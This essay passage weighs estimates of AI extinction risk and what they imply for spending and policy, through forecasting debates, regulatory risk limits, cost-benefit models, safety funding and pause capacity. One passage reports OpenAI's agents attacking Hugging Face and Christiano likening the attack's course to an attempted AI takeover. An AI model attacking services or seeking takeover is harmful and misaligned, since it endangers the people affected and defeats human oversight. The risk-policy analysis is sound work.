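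Participants' accuracy so far also does not show whose risk estimates to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant, between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of long-term risks. The next large group of XPT questions will be settled in 2030. The institute can then test whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about extinction.

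### What a year without disaster tells us

Suppose that at the end of 2026 someone puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 5%, spread evenly over the 74 years, or about 0.07% a year. If 2027 passes safely, their estimate for the remaining period should fall to 4.93%, because one year of danger is over.

The safe year is almost no evidence of whether her 5% was right. An onlooker who thinks that her 5% and a sceptic's 0.1% are equally likely to be correct should lower their confidence in the 5% from 50% to 49.98% after one safe year, and to 49.8% after ten. If the danger begins only once AGI exists, safe years before then are no evidence for either figure.

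Estimates with short deadlines are easier to test. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* attributes to Marcus Williams a 70% chance of extinction within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If an onlooker began with 50% confidence in that figure and 50% in a sceptic's estimate of practically zero, three safe years under those conditions would cut their confidence in Williams's figure to 23%. If the onlooker instead weighed the sceptic's estimate against a 10% chance per decade, roughly Evan Hubinger's estimate, ten safe years would cut their confidence in the 10% figure only from 50% to 47%. If governments do regulate AI, Williams's condition fails and nobody can score his forecast.

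### The case against using the probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to governments acting on estimates of the probability of extinction from AI. They accept that people can reasonably give probabilities for unique events, and they don't object to researchers forecasting extinction. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases, deducing it from a theory, or having a good forecasting record, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

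Car insurers have plenty of past cases, and choosing a different set of drivers for comparison might change their estimate of a driver's risk by only a fifth. Philip Tetlock, who helped to organise the XPT, argues that events that look unique can belong to a wider class. A Greek exit from the euro would have been the first of its kind, but forecasters could compare it with other failed negotiations. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction from AI is far more unusual than a Greek exit. Forecasters have compared it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

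Data on the harm that AI has already done wouldn't help much either. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* argues that AI has caused too few deaths for anyone to find a good trend. Any trend would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but it would describe today's systems, which aren't the ones people fear.

This part of the argument is convincing. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree, so weak precedents can still provide some evidence. But the XPT's sceptics and their opponents chose different precedents, and their estimates differed by a factor of more than 100, a far wider gap than the insurer's one-fifth.

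Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but scientists can estimate how often large ones strike by extrapolating from thousands of recorded small impacts. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is a model like Ajeya Cotra's, which starts from assumptions about the computation in the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider those assumptions much shakier, and they point out that such a model doesn't address loss of control.

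The objection applies less strongly to AGI dates. Sarma and colleagues think some inputs to those forecasts have predictive value, including hardware trends, investment and AI's fairly regular improvement with scale. They also acknowledge that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to show how well calibrated its methods are.

Forecasters have no precedents or theory to work from, so they rely on judgment. The middle half of the XPT's AI specialists put the probability of extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave answers too close to zero to see on the organisers' chart. Narayanan and Kapoor read the written explanations hoping to find models, but found speculation. One suggestion was that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. They are harsher about surveys such as ESPAI, whose combined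 figures they call "misinformative". Kauk notes that individual answers to ESPAI's extinction question range from 0% to 100%.

### Could a track record ever settle it?

People trust a weather forecaster without asking for an explanation if the forecasts keep coming true, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't justify such trust for very rare events. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event. Another does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overestimates anything rarer. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster scores better, we would need on the order of a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score, which punishes confident errors severely, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

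The number is so large because the exaggeration affects only one question in a hundred, and lowers the score only slightly even there. On the logarithmic score, the flawed forecaster loses an average of about 0.000025 points per question, while luck shifts the score on each question by about 0.3. Luck's effect on the average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so it takes (0.3 / 0.000025)², or about 144 million, questions just to make that effect as small as the flawed forecaster's average loss.

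Whether this kind of exaggeration can be detected depends heavily on how the test is set up. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could ever detect it, but if both forecasters answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and by a similar calculation about 100,000 questions would be enough. Nearly all of those questions would be about events that aren't rare, and so wouldn't help. If the test included only events whose true probability is below 1%, about a thousand questions would be enough. The flawed forecaster's answers would imply that ten of those events would happen, when about five would.

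Testing forecasters on a thousand questions about rare events would be a large but feasible project, and it could identify people who habitually overestimate small risks. It wouldn't show who is right about AI, because someone who judges the odds of floods and coups well may have no special insight into superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with an excellent election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year.

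They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates of extinction upwards. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who rated an event at 0% if it then happens, so a forecaster with only a vague idea of the risk has a reason to choose a figure near the top of their range. However, they acknowledge in a footnote that the best answer under such a rule is the forecaster's average. Someone who thinks that 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% are equally likely to be the true risk should answer about 3.4%. That person should also use this figure for a bet, even though it may look inflated beside the middle value of 0.1%.

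Narayanan and Kapoor thought the superforecasters' figures deserved the most weight, if any did, because earlier research had found that trained forecasters outperform subject experts. The XPT results published a year later don't support this preference, since the superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts overall and did worse on AI.

### Can governments do without a number?

Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' FAQ that there is no alternative to guessing. A government deciding whether to speed up a technology or regulate it has to guess how large the benefits and harms will be, whether or not anyone writes down a probability. Suppose a safety rule is worth adopting only if the risk of disaster is above 0.1%. A government that rejects the rule because all the estimates are unreliable does the same thing as one that is sure the risk is below 0.1%. Grace thinks the stated guesses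 of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever has to decide.

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that a government must justify its decisions to people as well as make good bets. If it stops companies from releasing AI models openly, it has to explain why to those who lose out, and they don't think it should limit freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They also doubt that numbers communicate much. Lina Khan called her 15% estimate optimistic when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, but Narayanan and Kapoor would use that word only for a figure about a thousand times smaller.

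But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader objected that people who can't estimate a risk can't be confident that a policy would raise it. The reader also asked why Narayanan and Kapoor, who want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, don't also require those policies to work if the risk is high. The answer depends on who has the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on anyone who wants to restrict freedom, which is a political principle that a person could reject while agreeing with everything they say about forecasting.

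A second reader argued that even an accurate forecast can mislead, because it already takes into account what people will do to prevent the disaster. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, a forecaster who expected a mission to deflect it would put the risk near zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the mission because of that forecast. For asteroids, we can avoid this confusion by estimating the risk if nobody acts. There is no obvious equivalent for AI, because companies work on making their systems controllable as a normal part of building a product.

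The same problem affects the surveys. A commenter on Hanania's article suspects that some of the optimistic researchers expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. If so, it would be a mistake to cite their low estimates as an argument against bans or restrictions. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking for forecasts under different policies, since officials can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether anything they do would change it.

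Grace also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the figures being accurate. The surveys show that some people who work in AI worry about extinction, though people have often claimed that none do. If that claim were true, everyone else would have a good reason not to worry. The surveys would still disprove it if respondents who wrote 5% would have settled on 1% after more thought.

AI researchers' worry about extinction doesn't show that the danger is real. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people go into AI partly because they believe it can change the world, and someone who believes that can easily imagine a change for the worse. The researchers' worry is therefore weaker evidence than the same worry from experts with no such attachment to the field. But many AI researchers also earn their living from AI, which gives them a reason to play down its dangers.

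Heidy Khlaaf complained in Scripps News that nobody can prove or disprove the prediction of extinction. Her complaint is fair when a forecast doesn't say how extinction would happen. But a confident claim that AI won't kill everyone this century is no easier to test today, so her objection doesn't support either side.

Grace calls the figures rough estimates, and says that most researchers' individual answers must be fairly inaccurate, since they differ so widely. She thinks the right response is often to study the problem urgently and in more depth, rather than to act on the number itself. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want governments to set policy by plugging 5% into a formula either, but they think officials should disregard the surveys, whereas Grace thinks officials should take them into account.

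### Ranges instead of points

A single percentage can't distinguish a risk that somebody has measured from one that nobody understands. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. From these you might estimate a 1/3 chance of rolling a star, but the true chance could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6, depending on the sides you haven't seen. Lohn calls the 1/6 "Belief", the strength of the evidence for something, and the 4/6 "Plausibility", what is left after subtracting the evidence against it from 1. The gap between them comes from ignorance, and it would close if you saw the other three sides.

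For extinction, an expert would divide 100% among confidence that it will happen (C), confidence that it won't (N) and ignorance. Belief is C, Plausibility is 1 − N, and the ordinary probability is C / (C + N). The concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration began with a median of 25%. An expert who claims to understand the problem could reach that figure by assigning 25% to a catastrophe, 75% to no catastrophe and 0% to ignorance. An expert with almost no evidence either way could reach the same figure by assigning 0.1% to a catastrophe, 0.3% to no catastrophe and 99.6% to ignorance.

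Lohn points out that the sceptics and the concerned group could agree on how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is. If both put it at 0.05%, the sceptics would reach their 0.1% by being about 50% confident that nothing will happen, and the concerned group would reach 25% by being only 0.15% confident of that. They would then disagree only about how strong the evidence for safety is. Nobody asked the participants for these numbers, so this is only a possibility, but two extra questions would have settled it. Lohn wants policymakers to ask experts how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen, and how strong it is that one won't.

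The method has trouble combining experts' estimates. For example, two people might be 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If they assign the remainder to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and their Plausibility is 100%. If they assign it to safety, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both measures, and another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn admits that this variation is an important shortcoming, and that asking for the strength of the evidence is still an attempt to "quantify the unknowable".

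A range also helps only if every value in it would lead to the same decision. Another of Hanania's commenters thinks a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction warrant much the same response, and for someone who agrees, an eightfold uncertainty hardly matters. But the XPT's answers run from about 12% to practically zero, and few people would respond to both in the same way. For an expert who is 99.6% ignorant, the range is 0.1% to 99.7%. That range may honestly describe what the expert knows, but an official would still have to decide what to do without knowing which end is closer to the truth.

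## What does a five percent chance of extinction amount to in lives and money?

In surveys of AI researchers up to 2023, the median answer was usually a 5 percent chance, for outcomes that included disempowerment as well as extinction. If the chance of AI killing everyone were 5 percent, the expected number of deaths among the 8.2 billion people alive would be 0.05 × 8.2 billion, or 410 million, which is more than the population of the United States.

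The figure of 410 million deaths is an average over a 95 percent chance that nobody dies this way and a 5 percent chance that everybody does. It is useful for comparing a small chance of an enormous loss with smaller dangers that happen all the time. It assumes that extinction would come fairly soon. If it came around 2100, most of today's adults would already have died of other causes, and many of the victims would be people who haven't been born yet.

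### Comparing the yearly risk with what regulators allow

Safety regulators usually set limits on a person's chance of dying in a given year. If a total probability P is spread evenly over n years, the risk in each year is:

1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

The table applies this to 0.38% (the XPT superforecasters' median), 5%, and 10% (the median in the latest researcher survey).

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Yearly risk if spread over ten years | Yearly risk if spread to 2100 |
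|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 31 million | 0.04% (1 in 2,600) | 0.005% (1 in 19,000) |
| 5% | 410 million | 0.5% (1 in 195) | 0.07% (1 in 1,400) |
| 10% | 820 million | 1% (1 in 95) | 0.14% (1 in 700) |

The real risk would hardly be constant, since most of it comes from systems that don't exist yet.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats the highest industrial risks as unacceptable and the lowest as broadly acceptable. Risks in between are tolerable only if they are as low as reasonably practicable, as Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues explain in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. For members of the public, a risk becomes unacceptable at a 1-in-10,000 chance of death per year. The Independent's *Nuclear disaster 'is million-to-one chance'* reports that the HSE asked the nuclear industry to keep within that limit, and within 1 in 100,000 at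 new stations.

A 5% chance of extinction is about 50 times the general limit if spread over ten years, and about seven times if spread to 2100. The superforecasters' 0.38%, spread to 2100, is half the general limit but five times what the HSE would allow at a new nuclear station.

The comparison is partly unfair because engineers estimate the risk from a factory or reactor largely from measured frequencies, such as how often valves fail and how often workers get hurt, whereas the 5% summarizes opinions. An inspector who finds a plant over the limit can usually also find out which part is causing the excess risk. But according to The Independent, the HSE couldn't estimate the risk from older nuclear stations at all, and *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* describes the three regions as applying to risks "whether or not they are quantifiable". A regulator could therefore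 judge AI under the same framework, but couldn't claim to know that it is 50 times over the limit.

In another respect, the comparison makes the risk from AI look too small, because the HSE's limit covers the risk to one person and ignores how many others would die at the same time. The Delphi study's experts gave many AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, with a million deaths as the threshold. IDM, an Australian trade publication, says many risk-governance frameworks would call that "intolerable". Yet a 10% chance over five years of a million deaths among 8.2 billion people gives each person a yearly risk of only about 1 in 410,000, far below the HSE's limit. Anyone who finds that intolerable must be counting the size of the disaster as well as the danger to each individual.

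### Asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the chance that asteroids and comets will cause an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in a million. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, quote his figures for other threats, which are 0.1% for nuclear war, 3% for engineered pandemics and 10% for AI. They also cite a 2008 survey at a conference on global catastrophes, in which the median answer was a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic causes human extinction before 2100.

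The 5% estimate for AI is tens of thousands of times the estimate for asteroids but roughly comparable to those for engineered diseases. All of these estimates except the one for asteroids are based mostly on judgment.

Nuclear war looks much worse when measured by expected deaths instead of the chance of extinction. Luisa Rodriguez combined expert and superforecaster estimates to get a 0.38% chance per year of nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and she expects the resulting famine to kill 5.5 billion people on average. That gives each person a yearly risk of death of about 0.25%, which is half the yearly risk from a 5% chance of extinction over ten years and 25 times the HSE's limit. Shulman expects fewer deaths, though still billions. If estimates like these are even roughly right, then for decades governments have tolerated a risk they would never permit at a power station,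 so their tolerance of a risk is poor evidence that it is small.

### What is a one-point reduction worth?

Governments routinely put a price on reducing the risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. They estimate it by asking people what they would pay, or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay they require to do dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. The $13 million above allows for some inflation since then.

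At that price, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth $130,000 to each American, or about $44 trillion for a population of about 340 million. Removing the whole 5% risk would be worth $650,000 per person, or $221 trillion in total, about seven times what the United States produces in a year.

The last sum is suspect because Americans couldn't pay it. The $13 million figure comes from the small amounts people pay to avoid small risks. Someone who gives up $1,300 may go without a holiday, but giving up $130,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person, could mean losing their home. So people won't pay 100 times as much to avoid a risk that is 100 times as large, and the value of a statistical life doesn't show how much they would pay to avoid a large risk.

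Scaling up to a whole population adds another difficulty. When a town puts a barrier on a dangerous bend, most of the taxpayers who fund it never drive there, so each pays very little. Extinction threatens everyone, so there are no unaffected taxpayers to share the cost. Applying the American price to the rest of the world adds to the problem, because people with lower incomes can pay less. At that price, one percentage point of extinction risk would be worth more than $1,000 trillion.

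The price also reflects only what people would pay to reduce their own risk of dying while the world goes on without them. Most would presumably pay more to protect their children and friends too, and perhaps for humanity to have a future. So the $44 trillion could be too high or too low, though the limit on what people can pay is probably the larger problem. Spread over ten years, that sum would be about 14% of American output, which is conceivable but far beyond the small sums the method was designed for.

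### Jones's model of how much to spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) deals directly with the limit on income. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, points to the response to Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP when faced with a disease that had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He doesn't claim this was the right amount, but it suggests that people will make large sacrifices to avoid risks smaller than those many experts see in AI.

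In his model, a typical person spends a share of their income, s, on making AI safer and lives on the rest. After T years, the danger either kills everyone or is over for good. The person should go on spending until the next dollar would cost as much in lost enjoyment as it would gain in expected future life. Enjoyment falls faster and faster as consumption shrinks, so the model can't recommend spending more than people have. The remaining risk is:

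δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)^(sT)]

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction that money could ever remove, and ξ measures how well spending works. It is the share of the removable risk that disappears if the country spends an entire year's GDP on the problem. Jones chose these values and ranges:

| Input | Main value | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0–2% |
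| Fraction that money could remove (φ) | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of that removed by one year's GDP (ξ) | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million, or 180 years of consumption | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives (T) | 10 | 5–20 |
| Weight on future generations | None | None |

With the main values, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or about 1.6 years' GDP in total. This spending cuts the removable half of the risk by two thirds, which lowers the total risk from 1% to 0.67%.

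The best share of GDP to spend depends heavily on how effective the spending is. If spending could remove only a fifth of the risk instead of half, the best share would be 5.9%. If spending a year's GDP removed only 20% of the removable risk, it would be 7.2%. More effective spending can also lower the best share. If a year's GDP removed 80% of the removable risk, the best share would be 12.5%, lower than in the main case, because less money would be needed to remove most of that risk. The best share drops to zero if either measure of effectiveness is five times worse than in the main case, or if the initial risk is only 0.1%.

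Jones then ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges above. On average, the best share was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When he allowed the initial risk to be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. In an interview article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) gives the practical conclusion as spending at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

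### A problem with the costs

Jones's main result fails a simple check. With GDP per person at around $85,000, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. This would lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. On Jones's own values, people would pay about four times what the reduction is worth to them.

A possible reason is that the equations count the safety gained from ten years of spending but seem to weigh it against only one year of lost enjoyment. Counting all ten years of lost enjoyment would have the same effect on the answer as making the risk ten times smaller. For a 1% risk, the best amount to spend in Jones's model would then be zero, as it now is for a 0.1% risk.

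With the same correction, the model's answer for the 5% risk assumed here becomes 8.3% of GDP a year, which is its present answer for a 0.5% risk. That passes the check, because it would cost each person about $71,000 for a risk reduction worth about $110,000. For a 10% risk, the answer would be 15.8%. So if this reading of the equations is right, the model still supports very large spending for someone who accepts the AI researchers' median, but not for someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38%. The average of 8.1% across the simulations would also be too high.

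Spending to reduce even a 1% risk would be worthwhile if it worked much better than Jones assumes. In his main case, spending a year's GDP, more than $30 trillion, lowers the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point. He chose that reduction for illustration, and no one has data that could replace it.

### The value of a policy lies in the reduction

A policy's value depends on how much it reduces the risk of extinction. At $13 million per life, a law that lowers the chance of extinction from 5% to 4.9% is worth about $4.4 trillion to Americans. A law that lowers it from 0.38% to 0.18% is worth twice as much, even though the initial risk is far smaller. If nothing anyone does can change the 5% risk, spending money on it is worth nothing.

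The level of risk still limits how much a policy can reduce it, and affects how hard a given reduction is to achieve. Jones's minimum of $310 billion a year comes to $3.1 trillion over ten years. At $13 million per life, and ignoring discounting, that spending pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by 0.07 percentage points. This is a seventieth of the danger for someone who believes the risk is 5%, but almost a fifth for someone who believes it is 0.38%, which is a lot to expect from research spending.

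Many policies might remove a similar share of the risk whatever its size, which would make them worth 13 times as much at 5% as at 0.38%, but the share could also vary with the size of the risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) simulates an AI company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research, most of it early on. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% in one case and from 25% to 14% in another. The reduction is larger in percentage points when the risk starts at 75% (24 against 11), but smaller as a share of the starting risk (32% against 44%). These figures come from a model with assumed values, so they don't show what safety research would achieve in practice.

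### Is ordinary cost-benefit analysis enough?

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments can justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes without any special concern for the distant future. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Ord's estimates to calculate a 17% chance of such a catastrophe in the next century, or about 1.85% per decade. That gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in a global catastrophe within ten years.

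They then put together a package of measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation goes like this:

1. Since the catastrophe would kill at least five of the world's nine billion people, each American's chance of dying falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
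3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the government pays everything now and the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces this to $646 billion.

The package easily passes a cost-benefit test, even though every assumption about prices and timing is unfavorable to it. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley's preferred estimate is that the package would reduce the risk by half a percentage point. At that estimate, with the main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

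Their method also mostly avoids the problem of scaling up. The package costs about $1,200 per American over a decade and changes each person's risk by a few chances in 10,000. Economists derive the value of a statistical life from similar choices.

The weakest assumption is that the package would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar. But on their most cautious assumptions, the package fails the cost-benefit test if the true reduction is below about 0.06 points, and no one can measure a difference that small. In the main case of Jones's model, spending $400 billion would cut a 1% risk by only about 0.004 points, roughly a twentieth of the reduction Shulman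 and Thornley assume. Their package also covers two other dangers, which may be easier to reduce than AI risk, but the gap shows how much these results depend on guesses about effectiveness.

Nearly $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion itemised would also go on preventing and detecting disease, and only up to $10 billion on AI safety and governance. The AI part is easier to justify because it is so much smaller. At the same cautious prices, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 117,000. A sceptic who puts the whole risk at 0.1% could accept that spending if it removed about 1% of that risk.

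### Counting people who don't exist yet

Both calculations so far count only ordinary benefits to people now or in the near future. Jones also tries adding one future generation, the same size as today's population, and values each member's life at twice the remaining life of an average adult. This triples the value of survival and raises the best share of GDP to spend from 15.8% to 29.5% in his main case.

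Some philosophers go much further and count the trillions of people who may live after us if humanity survives. On some views, the loss of all those lives would be overwhelmingly worse than the deaths of everyone alive today, so almost any sacrifice now would be worthwhile for a tiny reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley think governments shouldn't rely on this argument because it could justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents never leave, and voters would vote out any government that tried. They would let governments fund things that mainly help future people, such as refuges, as far as present voters are willing to pay. Jones's version shows that a government could also give future people some weight without letting them outweigh everyone else.

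### What the world spends now

Current spending on AI safety is far below any of these sums, although it has grown quickly. Stephen McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for 2017. DT Next's *Future-proofing* reports a later estimate by McAleese of a little over $100 million for 2024. That was 0.03% of what Jones thought could be justified.

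The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists grants by the main funders, which add up to about $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026, more than half of it from Coefficient Giving. Many of the figures are best guesses, some money is counted twice because funders give to one another, and some goes to work that has little to do with extinction, such as AI's effects on young people. Even so, the 2026 total is less than 1% of Jones's minimum of $310 billion. Funding may grow much more, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that a further $40 billion a year depends on two companies selling shares to the public.

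These totals leave out spending by governments and AI companies. The British government's Alignment Project has about £27 million for alignment research, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Nvidia has promised British safety researchers computing capacity worth $250 million over five years, or about $50 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). Company budgets are harder to find. McAleese estimated that four companies spent about $32 million between them in 2023, by multiplying the size of their safety teams by salaries and doubling the result to cover overheads. They probably spend much more now, but Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, thinks the people working on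 safety might still be few enough to fit on one transatlantic flight.

Spending on building AI has grown even faster. The Tribune's *AI infrastructure investment seen surging to USD 769 bn in 2026* (2026) reports McKinsey's estimate that investment in AI infrastructure and models will rise from $145 billion in 2025 to $769 billion in 2026. If the bulletin's figures are right, safety grants will roughly triple over the same period but fall from about 0.4% of that investment to 0.2%.

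At $13 million per American life, this year's $1.8 billion in grants is worth spending if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 2.5 million. A modest increase is therefore easy to defend, even for someone who thinks the 5% is far too high. But a hundred times as much money would not necessarily reduce the risk by a hundred times as much. McAleese's overview cites an argument that the field lacks skilled researchers more than it lacks money, though it adds that better funding could train more of them. If training takes years, a sudden jump to $310 billion would mostly raise the salaries of people who already work on the problem.

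## Which policies would a five percent chance support?

Two governments could both accept a 5% chance of extinction and still choose opposite policies. One might expect a pause to make AI safer, while the other expects it to hand the lead to a less careful rival. Leaving side effects out, a policy is worth adopting if:

(risk without it − risk with it) × value of avoiding extinction > direct cost + value of the benefits lost or delayed

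The 5% only limits how large the first term can be. The rest depends on how well the policy works, how soon it works and what people give up for it. The comparisons below use 0.4% (roughly the XPT superforecasters' median), 5% and 10% (the latest ESPAI median), and treat each figure as the chance of extinction alone.

### More safety research

Safety research is the easiest of these policies to justify, because it doesn't delay anything. Suppose the United States spent $10 billion a year on it, more than five times this year's grants from the main funders, for ten years. If an American life is valued at $13 million, the $100 billion would be worth spending if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 1 in 44,000. That reduction is 1/180 of a 0.4% risk, 1/2,200 of a 5% risk and 1/4,400 of a 10% risk.

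Even someone who agrees with the superforecasters could support this funding, as long as it pays for useful work. The field would need enough capable researchers, and their results would have to arrive before the systems they are meant for. Companies would also have to use those results even when this slows product development. Some safety research also makes AI more useful, since customers prefer a model that follows instructions, and this could bring dangerous systems sooner. If that effect were large enough, more research would increase the danger, and a higher starting risk would not be a reason to fund it.

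### Mandatory testing and incident reporting

Testing helps only if dangerous systems fail more often than safe ones and a failure stops the release. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) models tests in which a system's chance of failing equals its chance of causing a catastrophe, so a system with a 50% risk fails half the time and one with a 5% risk fails one time in 20. Such tests can pick out a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

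Their value therefore depends on how the 5% risk is spread across AI systems. Suppose nine in ten systems would be harmless and one in ten would have a 50% chance of killing everyone. If every system had to pass three such tests before release, only an eighth of the dangerous ones would get through, and the overall risk would fall from 5% to about 0.6%. If every system instead had the same 5% risk, about 86% of them would pass, and the risk would fall only to 4.3%. The same reasoning applies to a risk of 0.4% or 10%. Three tests would remove seven eighths of either risk if it came entirely from a few systems this dangerous.

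Outside testers also need access to the evidence. In autumn 2026 four researchers from METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the researchers' report because it was proprietary, and METR's access still depends on company policy. With a legal right of access, testers would no longer depend on company policy, though they would have to protect trade secrets.

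Incident reporting gives useful warning if small failures resemble the large one that people fear. Christiano argued in a series of lectures (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026) that the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, and that the main things missing were the ambition to take over completely and a view of humans as obstacles. If he is right, prompt reports of such failures are valuable at all three levels of risk. If the first serious failure would instead cause extinction, reports wouldn't prevent it, but they could still help companies stop ordinary cyberattacks.

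### Building the ability to pause

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). These tools might include inspections to verify that the largest AI data centres are idle. Anthropic had already called for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause", according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

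An option like this can be worth having even when using it today would be a mistake. Suppose there is a 2% chance that advanced AI is very dangerous, with a 20% risk of killing everyone, and it is otherwise harmless. The overall risk is 0.4%, which is too low to justify a long pause now. But if clear evidence of danger appeared, the risk would be 20% and a pause would make sense.

Suppose too that a pause would halve the danger, but that governments have only a one-in-ten chance of seeing the evidence in time and pausing effectively. Having the tools would then lower the overall risk by 0.02 percentage points (2% × 20% × 1/2 × 1/10), which is worth nearly $900 billion to Americans. If the chance that AI is very dangerous were 25%, the overall risk would be 5% and the tools would be worth about $11 trillion. At an overall risk of 10%, they would be worth about $22 trillion.

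These sums could pay for a lot of inspectors, but they fall to zero if disaster comes without warning or if no government is willing to stop its own companies. The tools are also dangerous, because a state that can shut down any data centre has a new means of controlling its citizens. Bostrom lists a drift towards totalitarianism among the ways a pause could go wrong.

### Slowing or stopping now

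Slowing AI development delays any benefits it would bring, so the value of slowing down depends on how large those benefits are. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), a working paper published in a journal in 2024, models how much extinction risk people should accept in return for economic growth. Charles Jones's later model of safety spending supported large budgets.

In its simplest version, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of use carries some risk of extinction. People should keep using it until a year of life is worth this many times a year's consumption:

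growth rate / yearly risk of extinction

Jones puts a year of an American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption. If the yearly risk is 1%, the ratio is ten, so people should carry on until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption. If the risk is 2%, the ratio is five, which is below the current six, so they should stop immediately.

With a 1% yearly risk, when to stop using AI depends on how fast extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with a number called γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. People should then use AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. When γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling. On Jones's figures, Americans are already at six sevenths of that ceiling, so even infinite wealth would improve a year of life by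 only a sixth. They should stop after four and a half years, accepting a 4% chance of extinction to become 57% richer.

Jones also considers a one-time choice between using AI and never using it, with all the danger coming at once. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

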